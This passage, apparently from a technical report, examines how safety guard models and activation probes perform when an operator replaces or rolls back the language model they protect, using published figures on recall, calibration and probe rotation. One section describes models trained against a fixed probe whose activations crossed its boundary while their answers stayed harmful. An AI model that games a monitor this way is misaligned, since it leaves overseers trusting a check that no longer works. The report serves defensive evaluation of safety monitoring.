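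If only seven of the answers were harmful, luck also had a large effect on the scores. A guard that blocked 11 answers, five of them harmful, would get MD-Judge's score of 55.6. Blocking one more harmful answer would raise the score to 63.2.

The calibration figures also suggest that most of Llama 2's answers were harmless. Llama Guard's calibration error on them was 10.5 points, its smallest for any of the ten models, even though its F1 was its lowest. This would fit a guard that passed mostly harmless answers with justified confidence. Aegis-Guard-Defensive had its largest calibration error on the same answers, 40.8 points, as one would expect of a strict guard judging many refusals.

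The comparison between guards on the same answers is still valid, because the base rate is the same for both. WildGuard beat the original Llama Guard on all ten models, which makes it the better choice for answers like these. The experiment doesn't establish that any guard's recall or false-alarm rate changed with the model, so it can't show that training on many models' answers would prevent such a change. An operator who runs a paired test should compare recall and false-alarm rates directly rather than F1.

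The base rate under attack may not change much when someone moves to a smaller model in the same family. *HarmBench* found that attack success varied widely between families but was stable within them, and it found no link between attack success and model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and that size range excludes the very small models that run on phones.

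### When the answer is blank

A guard that receives both the request and the answer may give too much weight to the request. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests with a single space. A blank answer is harmless, so a guard that was judging the answer should have called all 200 safe. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after the safe requests and 16.4% after the unsafe ones. The two earlier Llama Guards showed the same pattern, with 62.1% and 29.0% for the first and 63.0% and 21.5% for the second.

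A rough calculation shows how this could affect real answers. Llama Guard 3's odds of labeling a blank answer "unsafe" are 0.59 (37.1 to 62.9) after a safe request and 5.1 (83.6 to 16.4) after an unsafe one. Suppose, for simplicity, that an unsafe request multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 8.6, for every answer, and that the filter blocks any answer whose probability of "unsafe" is above 50%.

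Suppose a vague refusal would score 30% unsafe after a harmless question. After a harmful one, its odds rise from 0.43 to 3.7 and its score to 79%, so the filter blocks it. This false alarm often does little harm, because the user loses only a refusal. The opposite error can occur with a harmful answer that would score 80% after a harmful question. If the model gives that answer after a harmless question, its odds fall from 4 to 0.46 and its score to 32%, so the filter lets it through. A smaller replacement might make this error possible by recommending a dangerous dose in reply to an ordinary question about a headache.

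A blank answer is an extreme case, though, since it gives the guard nothing else to go on. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, every request was harmful, yet Llama Guard 3 flagged only 20 of the 992 harmless answers, or 2%. The wording of a real refusal evidently outweighs the request most of the time. (Their instructions to the guard left out its usual list of harm categories, which may have affected the result.)

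A filter that ignores the request can still flag refusals by mistake. OpenAI Moderation scored only the answers, and 32 of its 34 false alarms on Llama 3 were on answers that a simple list of refusal phrases identified as refusals. Most of these were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. Llama 3's refusals may have named the weapon more often than Llama 2's, which would explain why the older model set off fewer false alarms.

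A filter's reliance on the request can also make a paired test look better than it should. A filter that ignored the answers would block the same items for both models, so an operator who only counted blocks would see no difference. The operator can catch this by labeling the replacement's answers afresh, as long as the test includes harmful answers to harmless requests. If the replacement rarely gives any, the operator can make some by pairing harmful answers with harmless questions on the same subject. Repeating the blank-answer test on the operator's own filter takes even less work and needs no labels.

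### Tests of newer guards

The guards that Liu and colleagues compared date from 2023 and 2024, as do most of the models whose answers the guards classified. Later work only partly covers newer guards and models.

The best evidence on size comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested four judges (Llama Guard 3, an Aegis guard, the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge). They judged answers from Gemma 3 (1B and 27B), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B under several kinds of attack. Each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, which removes the base-rate problem. On average, the judges were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers. For example, on requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from Gemma 3 27B.

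Those accuracies are close to guessing, largely because of how the researchers chose the answers. To save labelling, they kept only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, and people then found just 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful. This selection removed easy refusals, so the harmless answers that remained were ones that looked harmful. It also removed any harmful answers that the first judge had missed. The small drop in accuracy for small models may apply only to difficult cases, and accuracy on ordinary traffic is probably higher.

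*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) included a newer guard, Llama Guard 4, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models acting as guards. The study gathered 54,179 answers from eight models to a common set of 6,795 harmful requests, then measured how often a guard's verdict on an answer flipped when harmless Wikipedia passages were added to the request. The flip rate averaged 8.4%, but it varied with the model that had written the answer, and the pattern differed between guards. Answers from Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 4 and the most in gpt-oss-20B. So a newer guard's stability can still depend on which model wrote the answers it reads. A guard that was always wrong would never flip, though, so the flip rate measures consistency but not accuracy.

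Other recent comparisons don't address the question. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guards, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten, but both used only requests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) and *YuFeng-XGuard* do score answers, but they organise their main results by dataset, and a dataset may mix answers from several models or contain answers from only one. No published test appears to report a current guard's recall and false-alarm rate separately for a model and its predecessor, or for a large model and its smaller sibling.

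Much of the material for such a test already exists. In the study by She and colleagues, eight models answered the same requests. They included Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at 8B, two successive versions of Mistral 7B, and gpt-oss at 20B and 120B. Someone would still have to label a few thousand of the answers by hand.

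## Testing a filter that reads the model's activations

Two models produce different activations from the same request, so replacing the model changes an activation probe's input even before the new model writes anything. The probe therefore depends on its original model more than any text filter does. If the probe reads only requests, the operator can test it on both models with one labelled set, because each label describes the request. A probe that keeps reading while the model answers still needs new answers from the replacement model and new labels for them.

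### Why developers use probes

A probe's score is the weighted sum given earlier, w · x + b, where x is now the activations. Converting scores to probabilities keeps them in the same order, and a score of zero becomes a probability of one half.

We can picture the activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the weights as an arrow in that space. The score depends on how far along the arrow the point lies, and moving the point at right angles to the arrow doesn't change it. If w = (2, 1) and b = −3, the point (2, 1) scores 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, and the point (3, −1) also scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2.

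The main attraction of a probe is its low cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. They put a probe's cost at about 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential. Their better probes scored every token, kept a running average of the scores and used its highest value. These did about as well as a separate guard model costing 2%. Probes that averaged over the whole request did worse than the smallest guard model they tested, because averaging over a long harmless text can hide a short dangerous passage.

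The researchers also retrained only the main model's last layer as a classifier. It added about 4% more compute in an illustrative estimate and performed roughly as well as a guard that added 25%. Like a probe, this classifier relies on the main model's activations, so it has the same problem when the model changes. Nobody attacked either kind of filter directly in this study. The test attacks came from people trying to break Claude 3.5 models, while the filters used Claude 3 Sonnet.

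Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their combined system of probe and guard model on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. It used about a fortieth as much computation as their earlier system, in which a guard model read everything. In separate tests on recorded jailbreaks, the errors of a probe and a guard model were less similar than those of two guard models, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

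Replacing the language model could undo these gains, because the guard model reads only what the probe passes on. If the probe scores the new model's exchanges lower and passes on only 60% of the harmful ones, the whole system's recall can't exceed 60%. If the scores rise and the probe passes on 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the filter needs roughly twice as much compute, since the guard model uses nearly all of it. Measuring the share of traffic passed on requires no labels, so an operator can monitor it from the start. But that share can stay the same even if the probe passes on the wrong exchanges.

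### When the models' vectors differ in length

The product w · x needs one weight for each activation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 activations per layer and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so a one-layer probe from the 14B model has 1,536 weights too many for the 7B model. The software will normally stop with an error, so the problem is easy to notice.

A probe can be just as useless when the lengths match. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 activations per layer, so a one-layer probe from the 32B model will run on the 14B model and produce scores. But there is no reason to expect the hundredth activation in one model to represent the same thing as the hundredth in the other. If the probe's direction is unrelated to the one that separates harmful from harmless requests in the 14B model, the two will be almost at right angles and the scores will be close to random. The average absolute cosine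 between two random directions in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.011 when d is 5,120.

The operator can train a new probe on the replacement, or fit a map between the two models' activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the rule for a linear map. One runs the same texts through both models and fits a matrix M and an offset c that turn the replacement's activations, x′, into an approximation of the first model's. Substituting this into the old probe gives:

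w · (Mx′ + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x′ + (w · c + b)

The new weights, Mᵀw, have the right length for the replacement model. Fitting the map requires no labels for harm, but the method works only if the map can match how the two models represent harm.

Results on other tasks suggest that a mapped probe needs its own test. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one came close to full accuracy after retraining. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) mapped activations from Llama 3.2 1B into the space of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with the larger model's probe. The AUC was 0.72 with one mapping method and 0.61 with another.

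### Probes moved from base models to their successors

Mapping is unnecessary when a developer builds one model from another without changing its architecture. Tsatsos (2026) tested this case in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger DeepSeek-R1. Each successor was the same size as its base, although distillation often involves moving to a smaller model.

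Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, the set pairs a request about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Each probe used the activations from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the request. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of request excluded from its training data, first on the base model and then, unchanged, on the successors.

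Tsatsos also measured how far the "safety direction", which points from the average activation on safe requests to the average on unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled | Turn | AUC on chat model | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
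| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the change in AUC was only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate collection not used in training, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest set is small, so losses of 0.03 or 0.04 remain possible for the two smaller models.

AUC held up partly because the successors' activations were easier to classify. Tsatsos trained a new probe on each successor, and its AUC was always higher than the old probe's, by 0.006 to 0.033. The gap was largest for Llama's distilled model, where the new probe scored 0.930 and the old one 0.897. Reusing the old probe was therefore less accurate than training a new one, even where the old probe's AUC had not fallen.

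How far activations move may depend on the kind of update. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that versions trained only by reinforcement learning had barely moved from their base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested several safety probes and found that most survived quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. An operator switching to a compressed copy of the same model therefore has some reason to expect a probe to keep working.

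The same study found that fine-tuning often made probes unreliable, which seems to conflict with Tsatsos. The models, the properties the probes detected or the measure of failure could explain the difference. AUC, for instance, doesn't measure errors at a fixed threshold.

### How much a turn should weaken a probe

The old probe should separate safe from unsafe requests less well after a turn. Suppose the two kinds of request form round clouds of points with equal spread, and their centres are a distance D apart. The probe measures only position along its own arrow. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ away from that arrow, the probe measures a distance of D cos θ between them. Each cloud's spread along the arrow is unchanged, so the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

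To compare this with the results, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation, measured in units of the clouds' spread:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B's distilled model, a fresh probe's AUC of 0.881 gives a separation of 1.67. The old probe's AUC of 0.875 gives 1.63, about 98% of that. The 34.9° turn predicts that the old probe would keep only 82% of the separation, which would have lowered its AUC to about 0.83.

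Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of each rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction, where it couldn't affect the score. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four models. For the chat models, the prediction was too low in two families and too high in the other two.

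The angle is also a poor substitute for testing the probe. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request began with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts. A 30° turn may therefore be a general effect of this kind of training.

### What happened at the old threshold

The probes did much worse as working filters than you would expect from their AUCs. Tsatsos set the threshold at zero, the default for this kind of classifier, and ran each base model's probe on three groups of new requests. One group contained alarming requests from OR-Bench, which labels them harmless. Another contained everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

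| Base model | Toxic requests flagged | Alarming but harmless requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless requests, up from a range of 29% to 42%. AUC on these requests and the toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042. Scores most likely rose for harmful and harmless requests alike, which would leave their order intact but push more of them over the threshold.

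If all the scores rise, recall should rise too. Suppose a probe flags 70% of toxic requests and 42% of alarming but harmless ones, and both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. If every score rises by the same amount until the probe flags 68% of the harmless requests, it will catch about 88% of the toxic ones. An operator who tested only recall would think the filter had improved.

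A threshold can also fail when the requests change, even if the model stays the same. For each base model, Tsatsos set the probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe requests. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. The operator therefore needs to reset the threshold using the replacement model's scores on requests like those the operator's users send.

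Before repairing a probe, an operator can check how much it improves on a classifier that reads only the text of the request. Tsatsos trained a simple classifier of this kind on short sequences of letters from the same XSTest requests. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on XSTest, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe scored 0.669 and the text classifier 0.640. An operator whose probe adds so little could rely on a text classifier during a swap.

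### A reported collapse from 1° of drift

By contrast, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a drift of about 1° in a model's activations cut a safety classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. They recommend retraining such classifiers after every model update. If 1° were enough to make a probe useless, none of the probes Tsatsos tested should have worked on the successor models.

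They ran online comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen models, recorded the activation vector at each comment's last token and scaled it to length 1. They trained a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that Tsatsos used, on these vectors. Then, instead of replacing the model, they altered the test vectors by adding separate random noise to each one, adding one fixed vector to all of them, or rotating them all together.

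The random noise rotated the vectors by much more than 1°. At the highlighted noise level, each of a vector's 896 numbers gets its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the whole error has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, compared with 1 for the original vector. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about arctan(0.60), or 31°. Real drift of 1° would need errors of about 0.0006 per number.

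The 1° figure does fit the fixed shift, because adding a vector of total length 0.02 turns the original by at most about 1.1°. The same setting therefore produces very different amounts of change in the two experiments.

Random noise also differs from the movement that training causes, because it shifts each request's activations separately and so scatters them. In the preliminary run by Tsatsos, distillation rotated individual requests' activations by about 16° to 38° (cosines of 0.96 to 0.79 with the originals), but the probes still worked on the distilled models. Training presumably moves the activations of similar requests in similar ways, so harmful requests stay apart from harmless ones.

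Even noise of 31° may not fully explain a fall to chance performance. Sahoo and colleagues' estimate assumes a typical score of 1 and weights of length √896. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reverse the sign of a score of 1 only about 5% of the time. But the estimate leaves out a step that rescales each activation before scoring, and this step could greatly amplify the noise.

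The result for the fixed shift is harder to explain. If v is the vector added to every activation, then:

w · (x + v) + b = (w · x + b) + w · v

Every score changes by the same amount, w · v, so the order and the AUC stay the same. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 afterwards should barely alter the ranking, because small shifts change all the lengths by nearly the same proportion. But Sahoo and colleagues report AUCs of roughly 46% to 52% for all three kinds of drift at their largest settings, and give no specific reason why a fixed shift would have this effect.

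The paper's finding about confidence is more useful. It reports that 72% of the classifier's errors came with more than 80% confidence, while average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Its other figures imply that the share of confident errors was about 80%, since 38.4% of all items were confidently wrong and 48.3% were wrong. Noise can reverse a score's sign without reducing its magnitude, and the classifier's confidence depends only on the magnitude. An operator therefore can't rely on average confidence to reveal a broken probe, whatever the cause.

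Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text about 20% harder to separate. But their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion, so the difference could be due to size. Tsatsos compared models of equal size and found the reverse, with fresh probes doing better on the chat model than on the base model in all four families, by 0.016 to 0.052.

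According to an appendix to the paper, real updates may cause different kinds of drift. The paper's results don't show that every update breaks a probe, but it is still worth checking the probe on labelled data after each update, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

### Moving a probe back to an older model

Tsatsos moved probes from base models to models built from them, while a rollback moves them the other way. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reports figures for this direction, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported that when probes trained on instruction-tuned models were applied to the earlier base models, their AUCs fell from 0.942 to 0.717 for Mistral and from 1.000 to 0.700 for Llama.

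Even with correct code, these figures wouldn't show that moving backwards is harder. Mitra's probes read the first few tokens of the answer, while those in Tsatsos's study read the request. Mitra's probes were also meant to detect a particular attack, in which someone writes the start of the model's answer to push it into complying. A base model may continue from that start quite differently from a chat model, so the task changes along with the direction of the move.

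The angle between two models' safety directions is the same whichever model the probe comes from, so the geometry alone is no reason to expect a probe to transfer better one way than the other. But an older model's activations may be harder to classify with any probe. The table uses Tsatsos's XSTest results to estimate what would happen if each chat model's probe were moved back to the base model. The last column is calculated from the round-cloud formula, not measured.

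| Family | Chat model's probe on chat model | Base model's probe on base model | Chat model's probe on base model (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.899 | 0.878 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.951 | 0.899 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.948 | 0.931 | 0.92 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, moving the probe to the base model lowers the predicted AUC by about 0.06. A fresh probe trained on the base model would do only about 0.01 better, so most of the drop comes from the older model rather than from reusing the probe. An operator can separate the two causes by training a fresh probe on the replacement model and comparing it with the old one on the same requests. Tsatsos needed only 450 labelled requests to train each probe.

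None of these experiments tested a rollback from one chat model to an earlier chat model, which is the most common kind. If both were built from the same base, the safety direction in each will have rotated away from the base model's by some amount. The rotations were 31.2° and 17.4° for the two successors of Qwen2.5-14B, so their safety directions could be up to 48.6° apart. Only 66% of the separation would then remain under the simple formula, though the real angle may be much smaller.

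If the earlier model has a different base, the old probe will probably be useless without a map between the two models' activations. Tsatsos cites 2024 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built models with hidden harmful behaviour and looked for directions in their activations that would reveal it. These directions carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Mitra also reported cosines below 0.02 between probes from different model families. The same warning applies to that result, but cosines that low are about what unrelated directions would give by chance.

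### Models trained against a probe

Developers can also use a probe during training by penalising the model whenever the probe flags its activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on a Mistral model and a Llama model that readily complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, training moved the activations across the probe's boundary, so the penalty fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful. When they kept refitting the probe during training, the answers became less harmful. New probes trained on the resulting models still had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

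An ordinary update doesn't reward a model for evading the probe. It may still shift activations enough to cause errors, but it doesn't specifically push the activations for harmful requests towards what the probe classifies as safe. An operator should therefore find out whether the developer trained the first model against the probe. If so, the probe may work better on a predecessor from before that training than on the first model.

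## Measuring the model and the filter together

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it. A test of the filter measures how often it misses harmful answers, but the operator also needs to know how often the replacement model writes them. The share of requests for which the user receives a harmful answer is π(1 − r), where π is the share that the model answers harmfully and r is the filter's recall on that model's harmful answers.

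Suppose an operator sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to two models behind the same filter. The first model gives harmful answers to 2% of them, and the filter catches 75% of those answers. The older model gives harmful answers to 20%, but the filter catches only 57% of those because they score a little lower, so fewer reach the threshold.

| | First model | Older model | Older model if recall had stayed at 75% |
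|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Caught by the filter | 15 | 114 | 150 |
| Reaching users | 5 (0.5%) | 86 (8.6%) | 50 (5%) |

The swap multiplies the number of harmful answers that get through by about 17. The model accounts for a factor of 10, because 20% of its answers are harmful instead of 2%, and the filter accounts for a factor of 1.72, because it misses 43% of harmful answers instead of 25%. Comparing factors is fairer than subtracting, because the filter's share under subtraction depends heavily on the model. Subtraction attributes 45 of the 81 extra answers to the model and 36 to the filter's lower recall, but the same loss of recall would have let through only 3.6 more of the first model's answers.

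By the same calculation, restoring the filter's recall to 75% would still leave ten times as much harm as before the swap. To bring harm back down to 0.5%, the filter would have to catch 97.5% of the older model's harmful answers.

These are rates per request, and a determined user can try more than once. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would succeed at least once 5% of the time with the first model and 59% of the time with the older one. Real attempts aren't independent, since some users learn from their failures and others keep failing because they have no trick that works.

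### Why separate tests can mislead

The share of a model's answers that are harmful and get past the filter is the model's rate of harmful answers multiplied by the filter's miss rate (1 minus recall) on those answers. A miss rate from a separate test can be used only if the filter misses this model's harmful answers as often as it missed the ones in that test. The two rates are often linked, because requests that get past a model's training may also produce answers that get past a filter.

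Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests are blunt and 200 are disguised. The filter catches 95% of harmful answers to blunt requests but only 40% of harmful answers to disguised ones, so its recall is 84% on a ready-made collection with the same mix. The first model refuses every blunt request and gives harmful answers to 20 of the disguised ones. Multiplying the model's 2% rate of harmful answers by the filter's 16% miss rate predicts that harmful answers will reach the user on 0.32% of requests. The filter actually misses 12 of the 20, so harmful answers reach the user on 1.2% of requests.

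Now suppose the older model gives harmful answers to 160 blunt requests and 40 disguised ones. The filter misses 8 of the answers to blunt requests and 24 of the answers to disguised ones, so users receive harmful answers to 3.2% of all requests. The filter's recall has more than doubled, from 40% to 84%, because most of the older model's harmful answers are responses to blunt requests, which the filter recognises easily. An operator who looked only at recall would think the swap had improved safety, although users receive nearly three times as many harmful answers.

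The operator can avoid the problem by measuring the model and the filter in one run, with the filter scoring every item but blocking nothing. If the filter screens requests, the model then responds even to those the filter would normally stop, so the operator can see which of them the model refuses on its own.

Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, made this kind of comparison for small models that run on phones. They put one request filter in front of seven compressed models, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Llama, and recorded the share of unsafe answers with the filter off and on. Their main measure was:

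1 − (unsafe share with the filter / unsafe share without it)

One way to measure a request filter and a model together is to calculate the filter's recall on the requests that the model would answer unsafely. This accounts for the link between the model's rate of unsafe answers and the filter's rate of missed requests.

With the filter off, three of the seven models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average. If that average applied to a model with an 80% unsafe rate, about 10% of harmful requests would still get an unsafe answer. With the same filter, a model with a 5% unsafe rate would drop to 0.65%. The automatic judge counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as unsafe, so some of the small models' "unsafe" answers may have been useless rather than dangerous.

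### Requests that only some models answer harmfully

A request filter that has no information about the model behind it has to treat a request the same way for every model. Liang and Liao (2026) argue in *LS-Guard* that this can't suit every model. Some requests, such as those about self-harm, are dangerous to pass to any model, but others, such as those about money laundering, are more dangerous with some models than with others.

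Suppose one model answers a question about money laundering by explaining how banks detect it, and another gives a workable scheme. A filter strict enough for the second model will also block the first model's useful answers. If the first model would have refused the question, the strict filter would block little of use. Using the same filter for both models is therefore most harmful for requests that one model answers safely instead of refusing.

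Liang and Liao address this with a filter that learns a profile of each model it protects. They send a set of malicious requests to each model and collect the answers. Three other language models then label each pair of request and answer as safe or as a type of harm. People who checked 100 of these labels judged 94.5% correct, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

The filter itself is a Llama 3 8B model with several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter trains on the answers of all the protected models. Each of the others trains on the answers of a single model. When the filter scores an input x for the protected model m, it combines them:

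output = Wx + γC(x) + (1 − γ)Sₘ(x)

W is the original weights, C is the shared adapter and Sₘ is the adapter for model m. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared adapter contributes, and the filter performed best with γ at about 0.7. During training, one penalty reduces overlap in what the adapters learn, and another keeps the shared adapter close to its starting point. The filter does not use the protected model's activations, but it does need the model's identity.

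Liang and Liao tested the filter on six models. The table compares its F1 score with those of WildGuard, used as released, and AegisGuard, which they list as involving training. The last column gives the filter's F1 score after they removed the model-specific adapters.

| Protected model | WildGuard | AegisGuard | LS-Guard | LS-Guard without specific adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
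| Llama 3 8B | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.840 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.860 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.249 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.232 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.216 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.950 |

The model-specific adapters help modestly. Removing them lowers the score by 0.016 to 0.033. The complete filter scores at most 0.020 higher than AegisGuard, and it scores lower on Claude. On three public test sets not used in training, its lead over AegisGuard was 0.012 to 0.043, but this was measured with only the first three models.

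The base rate may explain much of WildGuard's fall from above 0.8 to below 0.25, so the fall may be weaker evidence than it seems that a general filter fails on some models. All five guards that Liang and Liao used as released lost nearly the same proportion of their F1. On Claude, for example, they kept between 30% and 33% of their GPT-3.5 scores. Guards with different training would be unlikely to fail so uniformly, so the cause is probably in the test items or their labels.

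The area under the precision-recall curve, another of the paper's measures, supports the same conclusion. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of harmful items. OpenAI Moderation's area was 0.143 for Claude, 0.134 for Qwen-Plus and 0.124 for Gemma. Unless it ranked items worse than chance, at most about 14% of each model's items were harmful. By the same reasoning, up to 44% of GPT-3.5's items could have been harmful. A guard with 85% recall and a 16% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.83 if 44% of items were harmful, and 0.24 if 3% were. These figures match WildGuard's scores, so a difference in the share of harmful items could explain them without any change in the guard's recall or false-alarm rate. It wouldn't explain why the trained guards did better on these three models than on the others.

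Liang and Liao's experiment supports the idea that the danger of a request depends partly on the model, but it doesn't measure how much worse a filter performs when an operator changes the model and leaves the filter alone. They didn't try one model's adapter on a different model, and none of the six models is a predecessor or a smaller version of another.

### Before-and-after comparisons

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the best-known recent comparison of a model with its predecessor. Its researchers sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from the older GPT-4o.

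GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts, and GPT-4o to 43%. With 120 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples. Both models received the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise. On these figures, rolling back from GPT-5 to GPT-4o would have reduced the harm.

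It is less clear which filters were running. The summary in MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) describes GPT-5 as integrated into ChatGPT. According to Landymore, OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its API, the interface programmers use to reach the model, rather than ChatGPT, and that the test came before improvements made in October. If OpenAI is right, ChatGPT's filters weren't part of the test. The campaign group blamed the model, saying that GPT-5's training to give a partial, safe answer worked less well than the earlier approach of refusing. Nobody measured a filter's recall on either set of answers.

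In an addendum to GPT-5's system card about sensitive conversations, OpenAI also published scores for the model itself, comparing the 15 August 2025 version with the 3 October version. Higher scores are better.

| Type of content | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual or exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
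| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

If a score is the share of acceptable answers, rolling back from the October model to the August one would raise unacceptable sexual or exploitative answers from 9.0% to 21.5%. If a filter caught 75% of these answers from either version, the share reaching users would rise from about 2.3% to 5.4%. The extremism score would improve very slightly. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The scores are for versions of the model, with no separate figure for a filter, so the change was probably in the model.

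In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models without a separate filter and found that newer generations were not always safer.

Developers sometimes remove filters to study the model. OpenAI says that it and Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models when they tested each other's models in 2025. Those results therefore can't show how much harm would reach a user of the finished products.

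An outsider who can't switch the filters off can instead compare a company's API with its public chat website. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) designed an audit that sends requests to both. The API usually has fewer protections, so its responses give a rough idea of how the model behaves by itself, and the difference between the two shows what the finished product adds. Running the audit before and after the company changes models would show whether that added protection had shrunk. It wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because the website may also give the model different instructions and have other safeguards.

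Hidden safeguards make the causes even harder to separate. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with a restriction that could deliberately weaken its answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who received one of those answers would naturally have blamed the model. Anthropic's later help page for Fable 5 lists some work on developing advanced language models among the requests that trigger a visible switch to another model.

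A case where the model changes and the filters stay the same would be the most useful to study, and OpenAI has described something close to it. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, with the same set of safeguards as the July versions, which stayed in use in its coding tool, Codex. "The same set" may mean the same kinds of safeguard rather than identical filters. Even so, sending the same requests to both versions and recording the filters' results for each answer would separate the two causes better than any of the comparisons above.

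### Fallback to an older or smaller model

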